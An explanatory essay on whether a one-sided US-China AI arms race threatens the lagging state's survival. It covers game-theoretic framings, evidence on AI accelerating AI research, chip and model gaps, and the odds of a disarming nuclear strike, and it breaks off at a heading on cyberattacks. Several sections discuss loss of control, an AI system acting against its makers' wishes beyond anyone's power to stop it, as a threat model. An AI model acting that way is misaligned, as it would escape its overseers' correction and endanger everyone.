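# Whether arms races over advanced AI become existential once one side races and the other does not

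## The argument and the ideas it rests on

In an arms race over advanced AI, states hurry to build more capable AI than their rivals have, in the hope of gaining wealth, influence or military power. Most writing on the subject concerns the United States and China. Each can speed up its AI development at the expense of caution, or hold back, which gives four possible situations: neither races, both race, only the United States races, or only China races.

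If both states race, or neither does, they may stay roughly level. Two hurried programmes can still cause an accident or a war, but neither state need end up at the other's mercy. A one-sided race opens a gap, and the gravest claim in the debate is that the state that held back could then lose its independence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes this line as the essence of the case for racing, then argues against that case. The same fear helps explain why both sides might race, since a government that would gladly hold back may race anyway if it thinks holding back alone would be ruinous.

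### Two meanings of "existential"

An existential threat to a state endangers its independence or its government's survival, even if its people might live on under someone else's rule. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how America could reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest (2026) use the word "trampling" for using superior AI to undermine another country's survival. How bad this would be depends partly on who does it. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) observed that losing sovereignty harms a state less when the two sides share a culture or an ideology, or when the losing side's citizens expect to benefit. The same American lead in AI might therefore alarm China far more than Canada.

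The usual route to an existential threat to humanity as a whole is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its makers' wishes and nobody can stop it. This would endanger the side that races too. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out that anyone who thinks an AI could overwhelm a superpower's armed forces must also accept that the same AI, out of control, could overwhelm the state that built it. They add that a race makes loss of control more likely, because it draws people and money away from research on control, and because the very fast progress needed for a decisive lead would leave little time to work out new safeguards. They take no position on how likely loss of control is overall.

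Politicians invoke both dangers. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that rushing AI rules into law would lose the race to China, which he called "a threat to every single American", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. That June, China's president, Xi Jinping, had warned of a loss of control. Johnson's fear is a reason to hurry and Xi's looks like a reason for everyone to slow down, but China's government and many American officials have rejected calls to slow down.

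A government can hold both fears at once, as a numerical example from Katzke and Futerman shows. Suppose America is about to build an AI far more capable than people and sees a 10% chance that doing so will lead to a loss of control that threatens human survival. If it abstains, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one and that the result will be either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If the American government considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will build the AI because that carries the lower risk.

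The result depends on that way of counting. Suppose that China would also have a one-in-ten chance of losing control, and that the American government considers human extinction three times as bad as subjugation. If subjugation counts as a loss of 1, going ahead now has an expected loss of 0.30 and abstaining has an expected loss of 0.24, so the same odds favour abstaining. The physicist Arthur Compton went further when he discussed the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, saying he would rather accept slavery under the Nazis than run any risk of ending mankind.

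### What a leader might gain

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all economically and militarily useful mental work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is far better than people at almost all mental work. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or field mice.

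The difference between AGI and superintelligence matters for the balance of power. A state might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, and Katzke and Futerman think that rivals could then keep up by doing the same. In their view, the clearest case for military dominance requires a sudden leap to superintelligence. AI that speeds up AI research might cause such a leap, with each generation of systems helping to build a better one.

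A first-mover advantage is the extra benefit a state gets from reaching a capability before its rival rather than after. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, lists influence over standards, access to new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage as benefits of this kind. The state that comes second also benefits, since it can adopt the technology once it exists. Even a large first-mover advantage can leave the rival poorer and resentful but safe.

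A decisive strategic advantage is enough power for one state to impose its will on all others and keep that position. The essay *Counter considerations on AI arms races* recounts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2014 and defined it by the ability to achieve "complete world domination". How long the position lasts also matters, because a state that is behind but expects to catch up in a few years may prefer to wait out the danger.

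Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this advantage gives an AI race its finishing line. Without it, they argue, losing is far less frightening, because the other states could jointly resist the winner and might catch up in time. That seems right about the world as a whole, but the racing argument doesn't strictly need an advantage over every other state, because a leader that could never dominate them all could still take away one laggard's independence.

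### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, and the other responds in kind, even if neither wants conquest. Jervis gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid foreign coasts and cut off foreign trade, whatever Britain intended. Leaders make the dilemma worse when they are sure that their own arms are plainly defensive, because they then take a rival's objections as proof that the rival is aggressive.

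Two variables decide how severe the dilemma is. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its land is easier than protecting one's own. Jervis asks whether a dollar spent on defence offsets a dollar spent on offence, and whether it is better to strike first or to wait. The answer to the first question mostly drives arms races, while the answer to the second decides how easily a crisis becomes a war. Beliefs about which side has the advantage can matter as much as the facts. Before 1914, European leaders thought offence had the advantage and planned accordingly, but trenches and machine guns then gave defence an overwhelming advantage.

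The other variable is whether states can tell offence from defence. Where they can buy protection that is of little use for attack, such as forts, peaceful states can recognise one another, and an aggressor reveals itself by what it builds. Tanks are harder to classify because they serve both purposes. German tanks broke through the French lines in 1940, and a well-placed French armoured reserve could have cut them off.

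The worst case is when offence has the advantage and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Peaceful states then buy the same arms as aggressors and have the same reasons to strike early. If defence has the advantage, states can be fairly safe even when they cannot tell the two kinds of weapons apart. If offence has the advantage but the weapons are easy to tell apart, aggression is still possible, though a peaceful state usually gets some warning.

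No defence can stop nuclear weapons, but Jervis treats their effect as equivalent to an advantage for defence, because the attacker would be destroyed in turn. This holds as long as each side has a second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. Protection then becomes threatening, because a state that could shield its cities, or destroy the other side's missiles before launch, would be free to attack. So a leader that used its AI only to build a better missile shield might look to the laggard as if it were preparing a first strike.

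AI seems hard to classify. Rendall and colleagues note that it is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its abilities are imprecise. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful and expect a project to build superintelligence to be clearly distinguishable from civilian AI. This seems doubtful while the same companies do both kinds of work. As Patell and Guest observe, companies currently lead the American effort, and the government has already awarded military AI contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

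It is less clear whether AI favours attack, and Rendall and colleagues cite specialists on both sides. A growing advantage for offence also may not always leave states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a study from the research centre GovAI, models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They fare best when defence has a strong advantage, but as the balance shifts towards offence, their welfare falls and then partly recovers.

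### The argument in five premises

*Counter considerations on AI arms races* rightly objects that the case for racing conceals several premises, each of which needs its own analysis. The case can sound like the single thought that one side must hurry because a rival will get there first. For a one-sided race, the full argument runs as follows.

1. Racing produces a large and lasting lead.
2. The lead can overcome the rival's defences, nuclear ones included.
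3. The rival believes this and distrusts the leader's intentions.
4. The leader cannot credibly promise restraint.
5. So the rival must race, attack or reach a deal.

The argument can fail at any premise. Someone who gives each of the first four premises an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together only about a 41% chance.

Premises 1 and 2 concern technology and weapons. If AI improves gradually, the laggard may stay close enough to the leader to be safe. If the laggard's nuclear forces can still retaliate, the leader may not dare to attack even after growing much richer.

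Premise 3 concerns what the laggard's government believes, so it can be true even when premises 1 and 2 are false. Patell and Guest build their paper on this possibility. They say that a decisive advantage may be technically out of reach, but that rivals who fear one may still take extreme steps to prevent it, which would create a real danger of war. A government could also wrongly feel safe and do nothing while its position deteriorated. Real governments will probably fall somewhere between these errors. Patell and Guest note that a rival might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that America is on course to get it, or that America would use it to dominate others. The stronger these doubts, the less reassurance the rival needs to refrain from attacking.

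Premise 4 rests on a commitment problem, which is that a state cannot bind itself now not to exploit the power it will have later. This problem also limits what kind of deal premise 5 can refer to. If the laggard cannot rely on the leader's promises, a useful deal has to restrict what the leader is able to do, and the laggard has to get it before the lead becomes overwhelming.

The "must" in premise 5 is also strong, because a laggard has other options, such as stealing the leader's work. Katzke and Futerman think a determined state might keep pace this way, since even the Manhattan Project, America's wartime atomic bomb programme, leaked key information to the Soviet Union.

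### Best replies and two kinds of game

Whether a laggard should race depends on whether racing is its best reply, the choice that serves it best given what the other side does. When each side's choice is a best reply to the other's, neither gains by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

An arms race is a prisoner's dilemma if each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. The name comes from a story in which two suspects, questioned separately, face the same incentives when choosing whether to betray each other or keep silent.

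In a coordination game, each side does best by matching the other's choice to race or hold back. Jervis illustrates this with Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters who work together catch a stag, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everybody prefers the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay with the hunt may go for the rabbit.

The table ranks the four situations for one state, from best (1) to worst (4).

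| Situation | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| This state races alone | 1 | 2 |
| Neither races | 2 | 1 |
| Both race | 3 | 3 |
| The rival races alone | 4 | 4 |

The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma differ only in how a state ranks its two best outcomes. In both games, a state's worst outcome is to hold back while its rival races, so the best reply to a racer is to race. If the rival holds back, the best reply is to race in the prisoner's dilemma but to hold back in the trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that advocates of racing see a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman argue that the dangers of racing turn the situation into a coordination game, which they call a trust dilemma. In the RAND model, either game can arise, depending on how the prize for coming first compares with the shared risk.

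Trust alone may not secure restraint, even in a coordination game. Jervis notes that a hunter who will starve unless he eats today is likely to chase the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. States that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does before they respond. A laggard can wait if its nuclear arsenal is secure, but may not be able to if it expects to lose that arsenal.

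Both columns also rank being left behind as worse than a race between two hurried programmes. A government that takes loss of control seriously enough might reverse those ranks. If both governments do so, the prisoner's dilemma becomes what Jervis and others call Chicken, in which each side would most like to race while the other holds back, but the worst outcome for each is that both race. In Chicken the best reply to a racer is to hold back, so each side has a reason to convince the other that it will race no matter what. In the coordination game, the same reversal makes restraint the best reply whatever the rival does.

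## How a lead in AI could grow or fade

A state that races ahead in AI won't necessarily stay ahead. Its lead may grow, because better AI helps to build the next generation of AI and earns money for more chips. But ideas spread, and copying usually costs less than inventing. Premise 1 of the argument, that racing produces a large and lasting lead, holds only if the state extends its lead faster than its rivals close it.

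### How a small lead could become a large one

Suppose the leader's AI has a capability of 1.1 and the laggard's 1.0, and each state uses its AI to improve that AI. If growth is proportional to capability, both AIs improve by the same percentage and the leader's stays 1.1 times as capable as the laggard's.

If growth is instead proportional to the square of capability, better AI also raises the percentage rate of growth. With suitable units, capability at time t is then x / (1 − xt), where x is the starting capability. By time 0.9, the leader, which starts at 1.1, has reached 1.1 / (1 − 0.99), or 110, while the laggard, which starts at 1, has reached 1 / (1 − 0.9), or 10. The leader's capability is then 11 times the laggard's. The formula can only describe a limited period, since it gives the leader infinite capability at about time 0.91.

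Weak feedback shrinks a lead. Suppose each improvement is so much harder to find than the last that growth is proportional only to the square root of capability. By time 10 the two states have reached about 36.6 and 36, so the leader is 1.02 times as capable as the other. For premise 1 to hold, AI has to speed up AI research by more than enough to offset the research's growing difficulty.

Even in the explosive case, the laggard never falls further behind in time, though how much the leader can do with its head start changes. The laggard needs about 0.09 units of time to get from 1.0 to the leader's starting level of 1.1, and it reaches 110 about 0.09 units after the leader does.

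When a follower is always six months behind, the leader is twice as capable if AI capability doubles every six months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. An estimate of how many months China is behind America therefore means little without an estimate of how fast AI is improving.

Both illustrations treat capability as a single number, and the first also assumes that the two states learn nothing from each other.

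### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence of how strong this feedback is comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the company's research between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

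METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. It roughly guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers.

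The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily judge the estimate.

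A doubled pace is much less than the gains some of Anthropic's staff reported. In informal polls, staff using its most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, and individual productivity could rise a great deal without the whole company speeding up nearly as much.

METR (2026) examined part of this problem in July, after Anthropic said its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, the new code is as good as the old, and AI helps with nothing else, then under a standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas function, the researcher's output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. AI progress may speed up by less than that, because researchers also need chips to run their experiments.

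The bigger question is whether the acceleration will compound. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, says that if it does, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

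Others are more doubtful that automated research will have such a large effect. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say that rapid progress towards fully automated AI research has empirical support, but that it is less clear how much this would speed up gains in AI's abilities. Still, some recent forecasts have been too low. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

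AI now makes AI research substantially faster, at least at one leading company. This does not yet show that the feedback is strong enough for a small lead to grow explosively. A single doubling of the pace could be part of growth that keeps accelerating, or a one-off gain from better coding tools.

### Chips and money

Rivals can copy ideas more easily than chips. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, as of May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's computing performance in clusters of graphics processing units, and China had about 15%. These chips are used to train and run AI.

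If China's computing power doubled every year, it would need about 28 months to reach America's present level. Most estimates put Chinese models much less than 28 months behind American ones, so chips can't be the only factor. American companies also divide their chips among competing projects and use many of them to serve customers.

America restricts exports of advanced chips to China. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of RAND partly credit these controls for America's lead in models. But an export ban alone may leave a gap, because a company can use chips in a foreign data centre without importing them.

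Cutting off a follower's access to chips abroad could set it back. Suppose a Chinese company releases a major model every six months, so that its newest model is on average three months old. If losing that access stretched the interval to a year, the average age would rise to six months. The company would then be about three months further behind on average, even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before.

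How much export controls matter is disputed. The policy essay *2028* describes a future in which America leaves loopholes open and Chinese companies catch up or overtake it. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay republished by the Turkish site Kritik Bakış, makes the more modest claim that policy can shape the outcome "at least on the margins". It adds that whether China races will depend partly on how difficult Beijing thinks it is to catch up. Export controls may therefore affect how hard China tries as well as how far it can get.

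Revenue can also widen a lead, because a company with better AI can earn more, buy more chips and build still better AI. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. But the supply of chips limits how many companies can buy. If revenue keeps growing much faster than that supply, some of the extra money will probably go into higher chip prices.

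The effect on whole economies is more speculative. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the view that AI able to perform all human tasks would bring explosive growth, but concentrates on narrower AI. Even rapid growth would take a while to transform the balance of power. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and AI raises the leader's growth to 20% a year while the laggard's stays at 5%. After ten years, the leader's economy would be about 3.8 times as large. That is an enormous lead, but the laggard would have had years to see it coming and adopt the same technology.

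### How followers catch up

A follower can start from published research. Academics and companies publish much of their work, and other developers can use it without repeating the failed experiments behind it. RAND's *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) predicts that most discoveries made with AI will come from outside government and spread rapidly, including to America's rivals. This leaves Washington little time to turn each one into a lasting advantage.

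Another method is distillation, in which the follower asks a stronger model a great many questions and trains its own model to answer in the same way. The follower can gain some of the stronger model's skills without paying for all the work that produced them.

Spies can steal what companies do not publish or sell. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the model itself. Stolen research plans might be nearly as useful, because they would show which methods work. Kahl and Mitre think China is catching up fast through both its own innovation and the theft of intellectual property.

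Anthropic's redactions suggest that its methods would be valuable to a follower. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster.

Spending figures also suggest that following is cheaper than leading. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). American investment was therefore about 23 times as large, although the two countries' models are close in performance. The comparison exaggerates the difference in effort because it leaves out state funding, which is important in China.

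A follower may also put AI to use faster. Kyle Chan told a US House of Representatives committee that China's top models lagged behind American ones by several months or more, and described Chinese programmes to spread AI through manufacturing, healthcare, scientific research and government services. A factory may gain more from a model several months old that is well integrated into its machinery than from a better one its managers have not learned to use. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that limited resources and government policy are pushing Chinese developers to compete on measures other than raw capability.

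Some of these routes depend on the leader's openness. Rivals can distil a model only if they can query it. METR's assessment covered three unreleased Anthropic models, which finished training between July and October 2026. If a leader kept its best AI for its own research and published nothing about how it worked, followers would have to rely on espionage and their own discoveries. The leader would give up revenue from its best product, but a government that believed superintelligence was close might accept that loss.

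### How far apart American and Chinese models are

The research group Epoch AI measures how long Chinese models take to match the best American ones on its capabilities index. It found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

A related estimate is smaller. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but this is only indirect evidence about China because the comparison covers open-weight models from every country.

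The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a larger gap. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it called the most capable Chinese model to date, on cybersecurity, software, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning. According to The Decoder, CAISI rated the model level with OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier, and concluded that the gap was widening. DeepSeek had claimed the model was roughly level with newer American models, but CAISI found it close to the best only in mathematics.

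Stanford University's AI Index suggests that a lead in AI can fade. It found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, whereas the lead in May 2023 had been between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points, depending on the test. But models with similar scores can still differ greatly in ability if few of the test's questions are still hard for the best models. A difference in score also can't be converted directly into a lead in months.

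Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, reopened the dispute. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests whose results Moonshot published, and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. Developers can choose tests that suit their models, and DeepSeek's experience with CAISI is a reason to wait for independent results.

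On this evidence, the gap in public models seems to be roughly four to eight months. How large a difference in ability that represents depends on the pace of progress, which is often measured by the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take people. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months for coding tasks, while Fist and colleagues give seven months for software development. With a seven-month lag, the leader could handle tasks four times as long as the follower could at the faster rate and twice as long at the slower one, and neither ratio looks like domination.

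The real lead could be larger than public comparisons show, because they leave out unreleased models. Chinese companies may have some too, but Anthropic's unreleased models apparently contributed to its acceleration. The lead could also be larger in a one-sided race, because the laggard would hold back, whereas all these measurements come from a period when developers in both countries were working hard to improve their models.

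As a rough illustration based on METR's figures, suppose the laggard starts seven months behind and keeps improving at the old pace, while the leader improves 1.9 times as fast. After a year, the laggard would need almost 18 months at its own pace to reach the leader's current level. But the gap is usually measured as the time since the leader passed the laggard's current level, which would be only about nine months, so a laggard that relied on this measure alone could badly underestimate how far behind it was.

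Chinese developers presumably use AI in their research too, so they may also be accelerating. METR studied only Anthropic, so its findings can't settle whether the American lead is growing.

### What being first is worth

A better model makes a state more powerful only once somebody uses it. Jacob Stokes examines this step in *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He argues that reaching AGI first would not automatically bring international dominance.

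Stokes identifies five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between America and China, which Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026) summarises:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- the risk of losing control of AI systems
- wider political consequences

A lead in AI could also weaken the state that holds it. The first state to build AGI may also be the first to lose control of it. If the technology puts millions out of work, the resulting unrest could weaken the government that hurried to build it. A state that is behind might then gain by waiting, learning from the leader's accidents and adopting a safer version.

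The two countries may also be following partly different technical routes. Stokes notes China's investment in robotics and "embodied AI", AI that acts in the physical world. Some researchers think this work could give AI better internal models of how the world behaves and offer another path to general intelligence. If they are right, America could lead on language models and still be surprised by China's progress. America would get little warning from the comparisons above, because they mostly test work done on a computer.

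Kahl and Mitre divide the competition into five races. The first is the race to innovate, in which America has a narrow and fragile lead. They expect that being first may matter less as advanced models become more widely available, and that whoever uses them best will win.

The second race is to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Kahl and Mitre say American agencies lack early access to new models and buy technology slowly, while China's government can push civilian advances into military use. The third race is to spread AI through the economy. American companies are strong in software, but China leads in industrial robots and has factories that run around the clock without workers.

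The fourth race is to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres, software and technical standards. American companies concentrate on wealthy countries, which leaves room for China to offer poorer ones subsidised systems that are good enough for their needs. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety. Kahl and Mitre want America and China to end this one, and propose that they share information about AI accidents even while they compete.

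A serious objection to premise 1 is that a state could be ahead in models but behind in robots, or could produce the best AI while its rival builds more of what the AI designs. JPMorganChase similarly warns that decision-makers who focus on fast-moving developments may overlook slower ones.

However, automated research could make the first race outweigh the others. Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay series, that every month of lead would matter once AI began to improve itself rapidly. If Cotra's extrapolation proved right, a state with a seven-month lead could have superintelligence while its rival did not. The leader could then make up ground in the races it had been losing by using its AI to design better robots, reorganise its factories and write software for its allies.

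A superintelligent AI's plans would still need factories, power stations, trained soldiers and willing customers, and these take time. If the leader needs three years to turn a new kind of AI into much greater economic or military strength, and its rival obtains similar AI after seven months, the rival can use it to respond during the remaining 29 months. If the leader needs only three months, it can finish before the rival obtains similar AI.

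The disagreement is therefore about whether AI can speed up building and organising as much as it speeds up research. So far the evidence favours Kahl and Mitre, since followers have matched the best public models within months and AI has succeeded most where a computer can check the answer. METR's findings make it less safe to assume that this will continue. The leader would be most likely to gain a lasting advantage if AI research accelerated sharply while its rival held back or could not get enough chips to follow.

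## Whether a lead could defeat a nuclear-armed rival

A lead in AI endangers a rival's survival only if the leader can turn it into power that the rival can't resist. Aschenbrenner's example in *Situational Awareness* is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition defeated Iraq's army, then the fourth largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war. He estimates that the coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

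Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but under Premise 2 a lead can overcome even a nuclear-armed state's defences. Aschenbrenner believes this too, and thinks superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could fire.

### How a weak state deters a strong one

The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that North Korea's nuclear forces now make it quite secure against invasion, despite America's thousands of extra warheads. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and 2% of China's, and a minuscule economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a state would have needed one great power's protection against another.

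North Korea's second-strike capability protects it. An attacker that failed to destroy a few of its weapons could lose cities to them. A weaker state can therefore deter an attack by keeping some weapons safe and usable, even if it could not win a war or match the attacker's arsenal.

Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a much stronger opponent. Kim Jong Un, for example, would presumably risk more to stay in power than America would to remove him. By the same logic, deterrence is weaker when the defender has less at stake, so a nuclear arsenal is better at deterring an attack on the capital than one on a disputed border.

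In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state would outclass its rivals in contests short of nuclear war, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it would also have escaped nuclear deterrence. They think superintelligence might give a state a strategic monopoly, and they want states to threaten sabotage to deter one another from seeking one.

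To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. Patell and Guest report that Coates, in a forthcoming study, considers the technical conditions for this so demanding that even the only state with powerful AI would be unlikely to meet them.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Strategists call an attack that destroys a rival's entire arsenal a splendid first strike. Suppose the rival has 200 weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, two weapons survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%.

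If the attacker's chance of destroying each weapon rises to 99.9%, its chance of destroying them all rises to about 82%, which still leaves almost one chance in five that at least one survives. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need to reduce its chance of missing each weapon to about one in 20,000.

The table gives the chance that no weapon survives, for a large and a small arsenal.

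| Chance of destroying each weapon | 20 weapons | 200 weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 82% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% |

If the laggard builds ten times as many weapons, it roughly offsets a tenfold fall in the failure rate of the leader's attack. This trade-off favours the laggard if it can add weapons faster than the leader can improve its attack.

An attacker might not insist on destroying every weapon. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that most academics in the field think destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10% would devastate America. He contrasted this with American policy, which has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is much better than losing 20. In the example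 above, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each weapon would have a 68% chance of leaving no more than two. A government that believed its survival was at stake might find those odds more acceptable than most academics do.

The attacker would also have to trust its estimated odds of success. Fearon points out that a disarming strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps, and that nobody can test the whole operation beforehand. Suppose the rival has 200 weapons and the attacker's models give a 99.9% chance of destroying each one, but there is an even chance that the models are wrong and the true figure is 95%. The chance of destroying them all then falls from 82% to 41%.

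### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile silos are the easiest targets to find because they never move. Their main protection is that a government can fire the missiles before an attack lands. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, warns that a missile fired from a submarine on a low path could cover 2,000 km in ten minutes, which leaves little time to decide whether to fire. A state that fears losing its silos therefore relies more on weapons that move and hide, such as submarines and, in Russia and China, truck-mounted missile launchers.

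Aschenbrenner argues that better sensors and analysis could find even the quietest submarines. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise raise the possibility of a "transparent ocean". Pimpale gives a more detailed account based on cost. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build, because engineering, testing and paperwork make up so much of the price. A star tracker, which measures the direction a satellite is facing, can sell for more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

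With costs that low, a leader could launch a great many radar satellites to search for launchers on land and for the faint wakes that submarines leave on the surface. Laser satellites could detect submarines as deep as 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow them.

Submarines are very hard to find at sea. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that radar is of little use under water and that modern submarines are very quiet against the ocean's background noise. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they have sometimes collided with one another. A searcher would need an enormous number of underwater drones to cover even part of the ocean, and most can't stay out for long.

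One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single submarine could ruin the whole attack. If the rival in the example kept its 200 weapons on ten submarines, with 20 on each, and the attacker had a 99% chance of sinking each submarine, the chance of complete success would rise from 13% to 90%. But if the attack failed, at least one submarine would survive with 20 weapons and a crew that knew its country was under attack.

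Randomness also limits what any AI could predict. Fearon imagines a general who chooses a line of attack by tossing coins in private. The enemy's AI can't predict the choice before the order goes out, however intelligent it is. A submarine captain could choose patrol routes in the same way.

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, doubts in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that more sensors would expose every weapon. Lin's review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), explains that one of Geist's two reasons is that sensors fail and enemies plant false information. To make sense of unreliable data, an analyst needs a theory of which data to ignore, and more data of the same kind can't supply it.

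Geist's other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires. If sensors pick up 100 vehicles, each of which could be a launcher or a decoy, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> possible combinations. That number doesn't matter if a computer can judge each vehicle separately. But if it has to consider the readings together to make sense of them, the work can grow far faster than computing power.

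Lin acknowledges that this argument has limits. The mathematical result concerns the worst case, and real searches may be easier. A computer can also often find a nearly correct answer with far less work. That would be enough for most military purposes, but finding nearly all of a rival's weapons is much less useful to an attacker that needs to destroy every one.

The defender can make the search harder still, often cheaply. It can hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks, play submarine recordings underwater or drive its launchers faster. In a crisis, it could shoot down the satellites. It also knows its own forces better than the attacker does, so it can test its tricks in advance. Karadeniz (2025), in another review of *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, highlights Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which would use AI to deceive an enemy rather than to find its forces.

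Defenders do not always respond in time. Winter-Levy notes that America tracked Soviet submarines fairly well at times from the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because the Soviet navy was slow to adapt, though never well enough for a disarming first strike. A rival could see a leader launching satellites or filling the sea with sensors, but it might not notice that the leader's AI had become much better at interpreting images and intercepted signals the leader already collected. For that reason, mobile launchers look more exposed to a sudden advance in AI than submarines do.

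### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

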